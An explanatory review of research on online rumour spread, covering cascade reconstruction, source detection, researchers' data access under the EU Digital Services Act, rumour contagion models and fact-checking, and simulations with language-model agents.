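DeVerna and colleagues applied the method to 10,000 Twitter cascades from the week before the 2022 US midterm elections and 4,710 Bluesky cascades from March 2024. For each of nine combinations of α and γ, they generated 100 versions of the data. They then ranked users by how many reshares they had prompted, and compared this ranking with the one based on the platforms' records, which attribute every reshare to the original poster.

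Rank correlation is 1 when both methods put users in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. It was between 0.19 and 0.33 on Twitter and between 0.45 and 0.61 on Bluesky. After reconstruction, 91% of Twitter users gained a little influence on average, mostly taken from a few prominent accounts. With one setting, DeVerna and colleagues found that the two lists of the most influential 5% of Twitter users had a Jaccard index of about 10%. This index is the number of users on both lists divided by the number on either. For lists of equal length, 10% means that they share about 18% of their names.

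This is a serious problem for anyone trying to find the accounts that spread rumours most effectively. It does not affect the evidence on supersharers of fake news, because that study counted the links people posted themselves, not the reshares those posts prompted.

However, the low correlations do not show that the platform's version is wrong by that much. If a singer with a million followers posts something and a thousand fans reshare it from her account over the next hour, a few seconds apart, she is the true parent every time. But for a fan who reshares near the end of the hour, her recency probability is close to zero, because so many others have reshared more recently. At γ = 0.25 the method would therefore name her as the parent at most about a quarter of the time, and it would reconstruct a simple broadcast as many chains of reshares. The platform's records have the opposite fault,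 because they show a post that passed from person to person as a broadcast. DeVerna and colleagues say their method should not be considered more accurate than others, since no data on real routes exist to test it against.

They also reconstructed cascades from the 2018 study of true and false news on Twitter. About two-thirds of the original 126,000 cascades had no retweets, so there was nothing to reconstruct. In the 28,062 usable cascades with at least three accounts, they compared the links drawn by different methods. For cascades of more than about 100 accounts, the overlap between their method and time-inferred diffusion was consistently below 0.2, so the two methods agreed on the parents of fewer than a third of the resharers. Different reconstructions produced by their own method agreed about as poorly with one another.

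Cascades also became deeper, narrower and more structurally viral with a lower γ. Across ten reconstruction methods and three measures of shape, 122 of 135 comparisons showed statistically significant differences.

### Which findings about true and false news depend on reconstruction?

The platform's records show how many accounts are in a cascade and when they posted, so findings that need only these data are unaffected by the cascade inference problem. Depth, breadth and structural virality can be affected because they depend on who is linked to whom.

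| Finding | Does it depend on inferred links? |
|---|---|
| False cascades on Twitter were larger (Vosoughi and colleagues) | No |
| True claims took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people (Vosoughi and colleagues) | No |
| True claims took 20 times as long to reach a depth of ten (Vosoughi and colleagues) | Yes |
| False cascades were deeper, broader and more structurally viral (Vosoughi and colleagues) | Yes |
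| True and false cascades of equal size had almost the same shape (Juul and Ugander) | Yes |
| Sharing of false rumours fell less steeply with depth (Pröllochs and Feuerriegel) | Yes |
| False cascades on Facebook were deeper at equal size (González-Bailón and colleagues) | No, but it depends on treating the button a user pressed as the route |

A finding that depends on reconstruction may still be true. False cascades on Twitter probably were deeper overall, because they were larger, and larger cascades tend to be deeper under most methods. DeVerna and colleagues pooled true and false cascades when they compared shapes, so their results do not show whether or how the gap between the two would change under a different reconstruction.

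The comparison of true and false cascades of equal size is more vulnerable to wrong links, because a method that draws many of them in both kinds of cascade may hide a real difference. This might be one reason why Juul and Ugander found almost no difference on Twitter, while González-Bailón and colleagues, who had Facebook's click records, did find one. Facebook's penalties for Pages are another possible explanation. Reconstruction cannot have hidden every difference, because Juul and Ugander still found distinct shapes for petitions, news, pictures and videos.

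The way a cascade is reconstructed can also produce some of the findings. Cinelli and colleagues studied coordinated accounts, which they identified by their unusually similar retweets, during the 2019 British general election. These accounts retweeted faster than others, were closer to the original post in the cascade and had slightly more people downstream of them. Their speed was calculated from recorded times, but their position in the cascade had to be inferred. The first account to retweet a post can only have got it from the original poster, while everyone who retweets later could have got it from that account, directly or through others. A fast account will therefore tend to look central even if nobody noticed its retweet.

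Other researchers skip the reconstruction and merge all the recorded retweets into one network. Serafino, Clemente and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of flows in social media uncovers a new multi-step model*, did this for tweets linking to news outlets during the 2020 US election. They traced the shortest routes from the outlets and found about 5% of accounts one step away, 55% two steps away and 39% three steps away. But a link in this network only means that one person retweeted another's post at some point. A route from a newspaper to a commentator to a reader may combine the commentator's retweet of the newspaper on Friday with the reader's retweet of a different post by the commentator on Monday. Serafino and colleagues acknowledge that the network doesn't preserve the order of events, and they present their result as the likely overall structure of the flow, not the path of any one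 story.

### Finding the source from the shape of the spread

In *Rumors in a Network*, Shah and Zaman (2009) asked how well anyone could identify where a rumour started if they knew only who had heard it and how those people were connected, but not when each person heard it.

They assumed that a rumour starts with one person, that anyone who hears it keeps it for good, and that it crosses each tie after a random delay. The delays all follow the same exponential distribution, so however long a tie has been waiting, it is no more and no less likely than any other to be the next one the rumour crosses. The basic case is a regular tree, a network without loops in which everyone has the same number of ties, *d*. When *k* people have heard the rumour, they have *dk* tie ends between them. They are joined to one another by *k* − 1 ties, which use up 2(*k* − 1) of those ends, so the number of ties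 leading to someone new is

$$dk-2(k-1)$$

This number is the same whoever the *k* people are. Every order in which the rumour could have reached the group is therefore equally probable, and the likeliest source is the person from whom it could have spread in the largest number of different orders. Shah and Zaman call that number the person's rumour centrality:

$$R(v,G)=\frac{N!}{\prod_{u\in G}T^{v}_{u}}$$

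Here *N* is the number of people in the group *G* who have heard the rumour. *T<sub>u</sub><sup>v</sup>* is the number of people, including *u*, in the branch that starts at person *u* and points away from the supposed source *v*. For the source, the branch is the whole group.

Suppose Ana is connected to Ben and Ben to Carla, and all three have heard a rumour. If Ben was the source, the branches have sizes 3, 1 and 1, so his rumour centrality is 6/3 = 2, because he could have told either Ana or Carla first. If Ana was the source, the branches have sizes 3, 2 and 1, so her centrality is 6/6 = 1, because the rumour must have gone from Ana to Ben to Carla. Carla also scores 1. Ben has the highest score, so he is the method's estimate of the source, but that estimate will be wrong half the time because two of the four possible histories start with Ana or Carla.

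#### How often can the method be right?

The odds are worse for larger groups. If people are connected in a long line, the method picks the person in the middle. The rumour travels at random speeds in the two directions, so as it spreads, the true source is less likely to be exactly in the middle and the chance of a correct answer falls towards zero.

On a regular tree where everyone has at least three ties, the chance does not fall to zero, but it can never exceed one half. Once the rumour has passed from the source to a second person, the two occupy identical positions in the network, and nothing that happens afterwards can show which of them had it first. Shah and Zaman (2011), in *Finding Rumor Sources on Random Trees*, later calculated the exact limit as the rumour grows:

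$$\alpha_d=1-d\,\bigl[1-I_{1/2}(a,\,a+1)\bigr],\qquad a=\frac{1}{d-2}$$

The function *I*<sub>1/2</sub> is the probability that a random number from a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *a* + 1 is below one half. (This α is unrelated to the one in DeVerna and colleagues' method.) The limit is 25% when everyone has three ties, about 27% when they have four, and approaches 1 − ln 2, or about 31%, as the number of ties grows. No other method can do better on such a network with the same information, because this one always picks the most likely source. A platform that banned whoever the method named would ban the wrong person about 70% of the time or more.

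When the method picks the wrong person, though, that person is usually close to the source. If everyone in the network has three ties, Shah and Zaman's formula implies that the method picks one of the first four people to hear the rumour 81% of the time, even if thousands have heard it since. That could be useful to an investigator who has other evidence and needs a shortlist.

The source is much easier to find in some networks. If the number of people at each distance from the source grows only as a power of the distance, and the branches are fairly even, the chance of finding the source approaches 100%. The number grows this way on a grid of streets, but it usually grows much faster in social networks.

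#### What goes wrong in real networks?

Real social networks have loops, since a person's friends often know each other. The rumour could therefore have reached someone by several routes, and each set of routes allows different orders in which people could have heard it. Counting these orders is quick on a tree, but in general the problem is #P-complete. *Schemes of Propagation Models and Source Estimators for Rumor Source Detection* (2021), a survey, describes #P-complete problems as at least as hard as the corresponding NP problems. Shah and Zaman therefore approximate by assuming that the rumour reaches everyone by one of the shortest routes from the supposed source.

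People also have very different numbers of ties, and rumour centrality favours those with more. In one of Shah and Zaman's examples, a person with four ties scores four times as high as a neighbour with two, although the first is only twice as likely to be the source. Correcting for this improved results on networks with a few very well-connected members, but made large errors more common.

They tested the method on simulated rumours that had reached 400 members of a network. It found the exact source 16% of the time on an artificial "small-world" network of 5,000 members, and 3% of the time on a map of the US electricity grid. A random guess among the 400 would be right 0.25% of the time, so even 3% is a real improvement. Its wrong guesses were often within a few steps of the source, but this may not narrow the search much in a social network. If everyone has ten friends, one person could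 be within three steps of 910 others.

The assumptions behind tracing are a bigger problem than the arithmetic. In Tarnley, 12,000 people saw Lucy's post and only 300 had reshared the warning by noon, so a list of resharers leaves out nearly everyone who had heard it. The rumour may also have had more than one source, because hundreds of residents had brown water that morning and several may have come up with the same explanation independently.

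Public posts also have timestamps, which the method does not use. Researchers can usually find the earliest surviving public version of a rumour by sorting the posts by time, but it is much harder to learn where the person who posted it got the rumour.

### Private chats, deleted posts and other platforms

Sorting Tarnley's public posts by time would correctly put Dana first, but the version a parent retyped from a private chat would look like a report from a second witness. If the rumour had begun in the chat and three parents had posted it within a few minutes, it would seem to have three independent sources. Readers might reasonably find the claim more credible, and a researcher might suspect a coordinated campaign.

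Private messaging is probably the largest gap in the evidence, but nobody can measure its size without the missing data. WhatsApp cannot give researchers the text of messages because it encrypts them so that only the people in a conversation can read them. Volunteers can donate their own chats, but the other people in those chats may not have agreed, and people who forward embarrassing rumours may be less willing to volunteer.

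Deleting a post can also remove much of its cascade. On X, for example, ordinary reposts disappear with the original. A researcher who collected the Tarnley posts on Wednesday would find neither Dana's warning nor the reshares credited to it, and might conclude that the retyped version had started the rumour. Removals by the platforms themselves, such as those on Weibo, have a similar effect. Collecting posts as they appear avoids most of this loss, but the researcher then has to know in advance which subjects to watch.

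When a rumour moves to another platform, it usually arrives as a new post with no reference to the old one. Serafino and colleagues could connect tweets to newspapers because the tweets contained links, and researchers could trace the same links on Facebook or Reddit. Dana's warning had no link, and a screenshot of it contains no data that would identify the original. Researchers can search for similar text or images, but two similar posts may both come from a third that nobody has found.

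### Researchers' access to platform data in 2026

Much of the evidence on cascades comes from a period when Twitter let academics collect large amounts of data for free. That ended in 2023, after the company changed hands, and a year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on its platforms. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes a growing gap between the demand for independent evidence and researchers' ability to get it. The *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) of OSoMe, Indiana University's social media observatory, also describes increasing barriers to data. Bluesky is an exception. DeVerna and colleagues collected their data from its public stream of every post, although that stream also credits reposts to the original author.

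The most ambitious attempt to reopen access is the European Union's Digital Services Act. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines used each month by at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists access for researchers among their duties and notes that breaches can bring fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In August 2026 the European Commission added Reddit to the list of these platforms, which already included X, TikTok and Meta's main platforms.

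Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two routes to platform data. Under paragraph 12, they apply directly to the platform for public data. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, reports that applicants met inconsistent forms, delays and poor-quality data in the first year. Paragraph 4 covers non-public data, including the history of what a platform recommended to its users. A national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, decides who qualifies for this second route. Most of the large platforms have their European base in Ireland, so most of these applications end up with the Irish regulator.

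The paragraph 4 route opened in October 2025. By 19 May 2026 the regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that no researcher had yet obtained any data. In mid-September there was still no approval, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which includes notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

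One rejected application shows how demanding the process is. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on the day the application portal opened. Two of its members had already taken part in a pilot of the scheme. The team waited about 80 working days for a decision, and its application failed five of the seven requirements. Among other things, the Irish regulator found that the team had not proved its members were researchers, explained their independence from commercial interests in enough detail, or shown that they could keep the data secure.

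Some of this caution is justified. A history of everything a platform has shown someone can reveal their health, politics or sexuality, and a leak would harm people who never agreed to take part. But the platforms' objections are less convincing because, as Bruns notes, the same companies regularly sell such data.

The Commission has been more active over public data. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). It has also fined X in its first decision under the Act and accepted commitments from the shopping site AliExpress. The October findings against Meta also covered how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted commitments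 from Meta that will make reporting simpler and complaints procedures easier to use, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026).

Access to recommendation histories would help researchers infer cascades. They could see whether Ana's post or Ben's reshare had appeared on Carla's screen before she reshared it, and test how well follower counts and timing predict which one appeared. If both had appeared, researchers would still have to decide which one led her to reshare.

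Researchers would probably still have no access to private chats. *Regulating pressing systemic risks* reports that WhatsApp has passed the threshold of 45 million users, but the Act's rules for online platforms cover only what people share with the public. Researchers must also apply separately for each platform. A team following one rumour from TikTok to Facebook and then to X would need three approvals, and the only link between the three sets of data might be a retyped sentence.

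## Contagion models: rumour spread in equations and simple rules

When researchers cannot trace a rumour's actual path, they can still estimate how far it would spread by using a contagion model, in which the rumour passes between people by fixed rules.

### Ignorants, spreaders and stiflers

Daley and Kendall published the standard model in 1965. It has three kinds of people: ignorants, who have not heard the rumour; spreaders, who pass it on; and stiflers, who have heard it but no longer pass it on. People meet at random. An ignorant who meets a spreader becomes a spreader. A spreader who meets someone who already knows the rumour loses interest, because it is no longer news, and becomes a stifler. If two spreaders meet, both become stiflers.

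In Maki and Thompson's 1973 version, only the person who starts a contact can become a stifler. *The role of multiple repetitions on the size of a rumor* (2020) notes that both models lead to the same equations in a large population.

Let *x* be the proportion of ignorants and *y* the proportion of spreaders, and suppose each spreader contacts one random person per unit of time. The contact is with an ignorant with probability *x*, which creates a new spreader, and with someone who already knows with probability 1 − *x*, which removes one. So

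$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-xy,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=xy-y(1-x)=y(2x-1)$$

The number of spreaders grows until half the population has heard the rumour, and then shrinks. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time:

$$\frac{dy}{dx}=\frac{1}{x}-2$$

Integrating gives *y* = ln *x* − 2*x* + *C*. At the start nearly everyone is ignorant, so *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which makes *C* = 2:

$$y=\ln x+2(1-x)$$

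The rumour is over when no spreaders are left. Setting *y* = 0 gives

$$x=e^{-2(1-x)}$$

One solution is *x* = 1, in which the rumour never started. The other is *x* ≈ 0.203, so about 20% of the population never hears the rumour. The equations leave out chance, but Sudbury proved in 1985 that the proportion in the random version of the model approaches the same value as the population grows.

The exponent contains a 2 because each person who hears the rumour accounts for two contacts, the one in which they first hear it and the failed one after which they stop spreading it. If 8,000 people in a town of 10,000 hear it, that makes about 16,000 contacts, or 1.6 per resident. When contacts fall at random, the chance that a resident receives none is *e*<sup>−1.6</sup>, or about 20%.

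The 20% figure therefore depends on spreaders stopping after one failure. Duan and Ganesh (2020), in *The Proportion of the Population Never Hearing a Rumour*, studied spreaders who stop only after *k* failures. The same count then gives *k* + 1 in the exponent, so about 6% of people never hear the rumour if spreaders stop after two failures, and about 2% if they stop after three.

In the Maki–Thompson model, chance has little effect on how far a rumour spreads through a large population. In a population of 10,000, the proportion who never hear the rumour has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, calculated from the variance quoted in *Moderate deviations for the Maki–Thompson rumour model* (Wang and Yang, 2026). The paper also shows that the probability of the rumour reaching only one other person is 1/*n*², where *n* is the number of people who haven't heard it at the start.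 For 10,000 people, that is one in 100 million. This classic model may suit gossip in an office, but it can't describe social networks, where most posts reach almost nobody.

### When a rumour can fail to take off

People with flu recover after a while, regardless of whom they meet. If they infect fewer than one other person on average before recovering, the outbreak dies out. This limit is called the epidemic threshold. In the classic rumour model, spreaders stop only when they meet someone who already knows the rumour, and at the start almost nobody does. The rumour therefore always takes off, however rarely people pass it on.

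Nekovee, Moreno and colleagues (2008), in *Theory of rumour spreading in complex social networks*, made the model more realistic by letting people also forget the rumour or tire of it. Suppose everyone has *k* ties. An ignorant accepts the rumour from a spreader at rate λ per tie, a spreader stops at rate σ for each tie to someone who knows, and spreaders lose interest of their own accord at rate δ. The proportion *R* who eventually hear the rumour satisfies

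$$R=1-e^{-\varepsilon R},\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{(\lambda+\sigma)k}{\delta+\sigma k}$$

With no forgetting and λ = σ, ε is 2 and the equation is the classic one. In general, *R* can be above zero only if ε exceeds 1, which simplifies to λ*k* > δ, so forgetting restores the epidemic threshold. The stifling rate σ cancels out because stifling hardly matters until many people know the rumour.

Suppose everyone has ten ties, λ and σ are both 0.2 a day, and people forget the rumour after a day on average. Then ε is 4/3 and the rumour reaches about 45% of the population, compared with 80% if nobody forgot. If λ were 0.1 or less, the rumour would not spread.

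Most real posts seem to be below such a threshold. Luo, Hu and Sun (2026), in *Characterizing Information Propagation in Social Media with Branching Processes*, studied Weibo posts from 2018 about a talent show, a film and a killing in self-defence. Their data included the full repost chains, so they did not have to infer them. They used a branching process, a model in which each post or repost produces a random number of further reposts, without representing the network itself.

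After the first few steps, every 100 reposts led to an average of 57 to 75 more, depending on the subject, so every cascade was bound to die out. Original posts got many more reposts than later ones, which fits the evidence that popular posts spread mostly through a few large broadcasts. The model needed a separate rule for original posts, and with that rule it reproduced the main statistical features of the cascades. Luo and colleagues did not study rumours specifically, but other researchers have fitted a branching model to rumours about the 2020 US election.

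### Hubs and clusters

People in real networks have very different numbers of ties. For such networks, Nekovee and colleagues found that the threshold becomes approximately

$$\frac{\lambda}{\delta}=\frac{\langle k\rangle}{\langle k^2\rangle}$$

where ⟨*k*⟩ is the average number of ties and ⟨*k*²⟩ is the average of its square. If everyone has ten ties, the threshold is 10/100 = 0.1. If one person in a hundred has 109 ties and everyone else has nine, the average is still ten, but the average square rises to 199 and the threshold falls to about 0.05. A few well-connected people, called hubs, have halved the infectiousness a rumour needs. In the very uneven networks that Nekovee and colleagues studied, the threshold shrinks towards zero as the network grows.

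Hubs can also limit how many people a rumour reaches. Nekovee and colleagues solved their equations for networks of a million people with seven ties each on average. When spreaders stopped only because they forgot the rumour, it took nearly twice as long to reach half the people in a random network as in a network with hubs, and it reached fewer people in the random network overall. When spreaders stopped only on meeting someone who already knew the rumour, it again started faster in the network with hubs but reached fewer people there. Hubs hear a rumour early, soon contact someone who already knows it, and stop passing it on.

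These equations leave out the fact that a person's friends often know each other. In *Criticality of rumor propagation on small-world networks*, Zanette simulated the Maki–Thompson rules on a ring where everyone had ties to their four nearest neighbours, then replaced some ties with shortcuts to random people. With fewer than about 19% of the ties replaced, the rumour died close to its source, and its reach didn't depend on the size of the population. With 30% replaced, rumours that escaped the neighbourhood typically reached about a quarter of the population. This threshold appeared even though the model had no forgetting, because neighbours in a tight cluster tell one another the rumour and quickly run out of people who haven't heard it.

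In another version the ring stayed intact, but each contact had some chance of being with a random stranger. The rumour then needed only about 7% of contacts to be with strangers. This version is arguably closer to a feed that includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so ranking software could carry a rumour out of a cluster even if nobody's friendships changed.

### One exposure or several?

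In an independent-cascade model, each person who adopts a claim gets one chance to pass it to each neighbour, and every attempt succeeds or fails separately. If one exposure works with probability β, the chance that at least one of ν exposures works is

$$c(\nu)=1-(1-\beta)^{\nu}$$

In simple contagion, each exposure has the same independent chance, β, of making a person adopt the claim. With β = 0.3, the chance that they have adopted it is 30% after one exposure, 51% after two and 66% after three. In a threshold model, people adopt the claim only once enough of their neighbours have. This is one form of complex contagion, in which several exposures together have more effect than they would separately.

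A small network shows how the simple and threshold versions differ. Ana, Ben and Carla are all friends with one another, as are Deniz, Eve and Farid. Ana and Ben start a rumour. In the simple version, a person picks up the rumour as soon as one friend shares it, while in the threshold version two friends must have shared it.

| Ties between the two groups | People reached, one exposure enough | People reached, two needed |
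|---|---|---|
| Carla–Deniz | 6 | 3 |
| Carla–Deniz, Ben–Deniz | 6 | 4 |
| Carla–Deniz, Ben–Deniz, Carla–Eve | 6 | 6 |

With one tie between the groups, Carla hears from both Ana and Ben, but Deniz hears only from Carla, so the threshold rumour stops. A second tie is enough to convince Deniz, who can't persuade Eve or Farid alone. With a third tie, Eve hears from both Deniz and Carla, and Farid then hears from Deniz and Eve. A single long-distance tie is enough to spread a simple contagion but not this complex one, which needs overlapping friendships.

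Real resharing may fit neither rule. Luo and colleagues describe evidence that the probability of forwarding something rises over the first few exposures, then levels off or falls. In both models, an extra exposure never makes anyone less likely to share.

### How many people must check a claim?

A rumour may also have to compete with its correction. In the model that Tambuscio, Ruffo and colleagues (2015), in *Fact-checking Effect on Viral Hoaxes*, proposed, each person is a believer who spreads a hoax, a fact-checker who spreads the correction, or neutral. At each step, a neutral person takes a side with probability β, and the choice of side depends on their neighbours. If *n<sub>B</sub>* of these are believers and *n<sub>F</sub>* are fact-checkers, the probability of becoming a believer is

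$$f=\beta\,\frac{n_B(1+c)}{n_B(1+c)+n_F(1-c)}$$

where *c*, between 0 and 1, is the credibility of the hoax. Believers may also check the claim for themselves and switch sides, with probability *p*<sub>check</sub>, and anyone may forget the matter and become neutral again, with probability *p*<sub>forget</sub>. Tambuscio and colleagues calculated that the hoax disappears if

$$p_{\text{check}}\ge\frac{2c}{1-c}\,p_{\text{forget}}$$

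The table applies this formula to a population in which 10% of people forget at each step.

| Credibility *c* | Chance of siding with the hoax when neighbours are evenly split | Believers who must check at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 80% |

Tambuscio and colleagues concluded from their simulations that fairly little fact-checking could remove even a very credible hoax. Under their formula, however, fairly little checking is enough only for doubtful claims, and credible ones need an implausible amount.

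Even the 9% is less encouraging than it looks, because the model also relies on fact-checkers recruiting their neighbours. With a spreading rate of β = 0.5, a value the researchers used, 83% of the population are fact-checkers at any moment once the hoax has gone. Nearly everyone has to pass on the correction, even though few need to check the claim themselves. The formula omits β only because the model assumes that the hoax and the correction spread at the same rate. That assumption would have been too optimistic in Tarnley, where the correction reached far fewer people than the warning.

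Tambuscio, Oliveira and colleagues (2016), in *Network Segregation in a Model of Misinformation and Fact-checking*, divided the population into a gullible group and a sceptical one. When people forgot slowly, separating the groups increased the number of believers, because the gullible had fewer ties to sceptics who could correct them. When people forgot quickly, ties between the groups mainly spread the hoax to the sceptics, and separating the groups made no overall difference.

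If nobody checks, the hoax takes over the whole population and the correction dies out, even when the hoax is only slightly more credible. In *Fact-checking strategies to limit urban legends spreading in a segregated society*, Tambuscio and Ruffo (2019) made 100 of 1,000 simulated people permanent fact-checkers. When placed at random, the fact-checkers had a small effect on a doubtful hoax and almost none on a credible one. Placing them at the hubs nearly eliminated the doubtful hoax and substantially reduced the credible one. Placing them on the border between a gullible and a sceptical group worked only if they covered every tie across it, because the hoax eventually spread through any tie left uncovered.

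In this version, separating the groups helped the correction survive, because only the sceptics could keep it going. Whether segregation helps or hurts the correction therefore depends on whether believers ever check the rumour, and nobody has measured how often they do for a typical rumour. According to the 2015 paper, the model still needed testing against real hoaxes.

### Equations or individual agents?

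The equations for rumours and epidemics describe whole groups, for example by tracking the proportion of people who are spreaders. In an agent-based model, a computer simulates each person separately, and the overall pattern emerges from their interactions. Modellers can easily give people different friends, habits and loyalties, but they have more settings to choose, and the simulation takes longer to run.

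Berceanu, Bertolotti and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the mechanisms of infodemics*, compared the two approaches. They began with six standard epidemic models. In SIS, for example, infected people can become susceptible again, while in SIR they recover and stay immune. The researchers wrote each model both as equations and as a simple agent-based model, in which agents move around a grid and pass false information to others nearby. An enhanced version added media outlets where agents could leave true or false information for others to find. It also had two social groups, whose members believed false information only from their own group.

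In more than 11,000 experiments, the results from the equations and the agents matched closely in some cases but not in others. In one set of runs with the simple agents, the correlation between the two versions' infection curves averaged 0.84 for SIR but only 0.21 for SIS. Two models with the same states and nominally the same rates can therefore make different predictions.

The researchers then fitted the SIS versions to Romanian survey data on willingness to be vaccinated against COVID-19, with 19 data points over 36 weeks in 2020 and 2021. They counted people who would accept the vaccine as susceptible and people who would refuse it as infected. A perfect fit would have a correlation of 1 and an error of 0.

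| Model | Settings fitted to the data | Correlation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced agents | 11 | 0.872 | 0.055 |
| Equations, fitted separately | 3 | 0.714 | 0.086 |
| Simple agents, using the enhanced agents' settings | none of their own | 0.391 | 0.103 |
| Equations, using the enhanced agents' settings | none of their own | −0.067 | 0.418 |

The fair comparison is between the first two rows, where the lead is much smaller. The abstract instead compares the first row with the last two, which makes the equations look very poor. However, a rate that suits agents moving around a grid won't necessarily suit an equation in which everybody mixes.

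Berceanu and colleagues argue that the enhanced model does better because of its structure, not just because it has more settings. They point out that it reproduced a reversal in opinion around October 2020, when COVID-19 cases in Romania rose sharply. The SIS equations cannot produce a reversal because the next change depends only on the current proportion of refusers, so if refusal rises from 40% once, it will rise from 40% every time. That is a good reason to reject those equations, but an equation whose infection rate varied with the number of COVID-19 cases could also produce a reversal.

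With 11 adjustable settings and only 19 data points, a close fit is weak evidence that the mechanism is right. A better test would have been to fit both models to the first 12 points and see which better predicted the other seven. The survey measured willingness to be vaccinated, which can also change for reasons unrelated to rumours.

### How far does the comparison with disease hold?

Unlike measles, a rumour spreads because people choose to pass it on. In Tarnley, Imran reshared a warning he thought was nonsense. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people whose belief in a conspiracy theory had grown were hardly more willing to post about it. Most contagion models merge hearing, believing and sharing into a single infected state, so they can't represent either case. A modeller can add states, but each one needs rates that somebody has to measure.

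Berceanu and colleagues also question whether belief spreads like an infection. They note that repeating a claim makes people more likely to believe it, whether it is true or false, and that people's other beliefs may support or undermine it. Information also doesn't need physical contact to spread, since a post can stay online for anyone to find.

A rumour can also change in a single retelling. Dana wrote that something had got into the reservoir. If one person changed this to "may have got in" and another to "poison", the three versions would probably differ in how believable and how alarming they were. A standard contagion model has one rumour with one infectiousness. Viruses mutate too, so this is more a gap in the simple models than a flaw in the comparison with disease. But people often change a story to suit the next listener, whereas a virus doesn't mutate to suit its next host.

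Ranked feeds make a claim's infectiousness depend on what happens across the whole platform. *Network localization governs social contagion dynamics with macro-level reinforcement* (2025) models infectiousness as the claim's initial appeal plus a term proportional to the share of the population that has already adopted it. Visible popularity or a recommendation system could have this effect. If the initial value is 0.1 and the added term reaches 0.1 when half the population has adopted the claim, its infectiousness has doubled by that point. But a platform can change its ranking overnight, so rates measured one month may be wrong the next.

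Comparing rumours to diseases is still useful for some purposes. Juul and Ugander could explain their findings about true and false cascades on Twitter with a simple contagion model in which the two differed in infectiousness. Luo and colleagues report that an epidemic model with a low infection rate matched several findings about online diffusion but failed to reproduce the variety of cascade shapes.

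### Several mechanisms, one curve

If a rumour spreads slowly at first and then speeds up more than a simple contagion would, people may need to hear it from several friends before passing it on. Hébert-Dufresne, Scarpino and Young (2019) showed in *Interacting contagions are indistinguishable from social reinforcement* that interaction with a second rumour could produce exactly the same curve.

Imagine one rumour that a vaccine is dangerous and another that the government hides evidence. Each spreads as a simple contagion, but people who hold both are *a* times as persuasive. If β₁ is the ordinary infectiousness of the vaccine rumour and *q* is the share of its spreaders who also spread the other one, its average infectiousness is

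$$\beta_1\,[1+(a-1)q]$$

With *a* = 3, the vaccine rumour's infectiousness doubles as *q* rises from 0 to 50%. Someone who recorded only the vaccine rumour would see it become more infectious as it spread, and might conclude that people were responding to repeated exposure. In a population that mixes at random, the two explanations give identical curves, so even perfect data on that rumour alone could not show which was correct. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues also simulated networks of 10,000 people in tight groups. Measures such as how many infected neighbours people had when they caught the rumour could be used to distinguish both mechanisms from simple contagion, but not from each other.

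Differences between communities can have a similar effect. In *Emergent contagion complexity*, Tang, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) simulated two communities with few ties between them. Both followed the simple rule, but a single exposure caused infection 1% of the time in the first community and 4% in the second. The contagion therefore spread more in the second, and most people with many infected neighbours were there. If people with one infected neighbour are mostly in the first community and people with ten are mostly in the second, the chance of infection seems to rise from 1% to about 34%. Within one community, ten independent exposures could raise it tenfold at most. When the researchers fitted a single rule to everyone, they got the S-shaped curve that people usually take as a sign of complex contagion.

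Tang and colleagues also found a way to distinguish these cases. They fitted models with one rule or several to part of the population and tested how well each predicted the rest. Adding a second rule sharply improved the predictions when the data came from two simple rules, but didn't improve them when the data came from a single complex rule. So far they have shown this only in simulations, and the method requires the whole network and a record of who was infected when. Outside researchers rarely have either for a real platform.

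Other methods need less data. *Distinguishing simple and complex contagion processes on networks* (2023) proposes one that classifies a single outbreak as simple, threshold-based or dependent on groups. *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view* (2024) describes another, developed partly on Twitter data, that allows different people to follow different rules. Both methods choose from a short list of mechanisms, so a factor missing from the list, such as an unrecorded second rumour, might still cause errors.

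The choice of mechanism matters when someone uses the model to decide what a platform should do. If people share a rumour only after seeing it several times, hiding some posts about it could stop it completely, because many users would never see it often enough to share it. If a second rumour makes the first more persuasive, correcting the second might do more good, but nobody would discover that from a model of only one rumour.

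## Language-model agents: how AI-driven simulations of rumours work

Standard contagion models ignore the wording of a rumour, but language-model agents can respond to it. Each agent writes text that other agents read, so agents can alter a rumour as they retell it, object to it, or stop believing it after reading a good rebuttal. The modeller doesn't have to set a rate for any of these events, but no longer knows exactly which rule the agents follow.

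### One turn in a simulated network

Hu, Liakopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents*, built one of the simpler simulations of this kind. All their agents run on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and differ only in the prompt, which is the text the program sends to the model. One agent is Leo, a 35-year-old software developer with the traits "analytical" and "persistent". He has a list of friends, a history of posts he can see, and a record of which rumours he believes. Before the first turn, the program puts each rumour into the post history of a starting agent. It then repeats five steps:

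1. The program chooses one agent, either at random or with a probability proportional to the agent's number of friends.
2. It sends the model a prompt containing the agent's persona, friends, post history and earlier beliefs, along with a list of all the rumours in the experiment.
3. The model writes a new post in that persona, which may repeat a rumour, criticise it or ignore it.
4. The model marks every rumour on the list as true or false.
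5. The program adds the post to the histories of the agent and all the agent's friends, and stores the marks as the agent's new beliefs.

If Leo posts that someone has found a living dinosaur, each of his friends "reads" the post only when the program next chooses that friend, and other posts may have arrived by then. Saying that an agent believes a rumour means only that the model's most recent label for it was "true".

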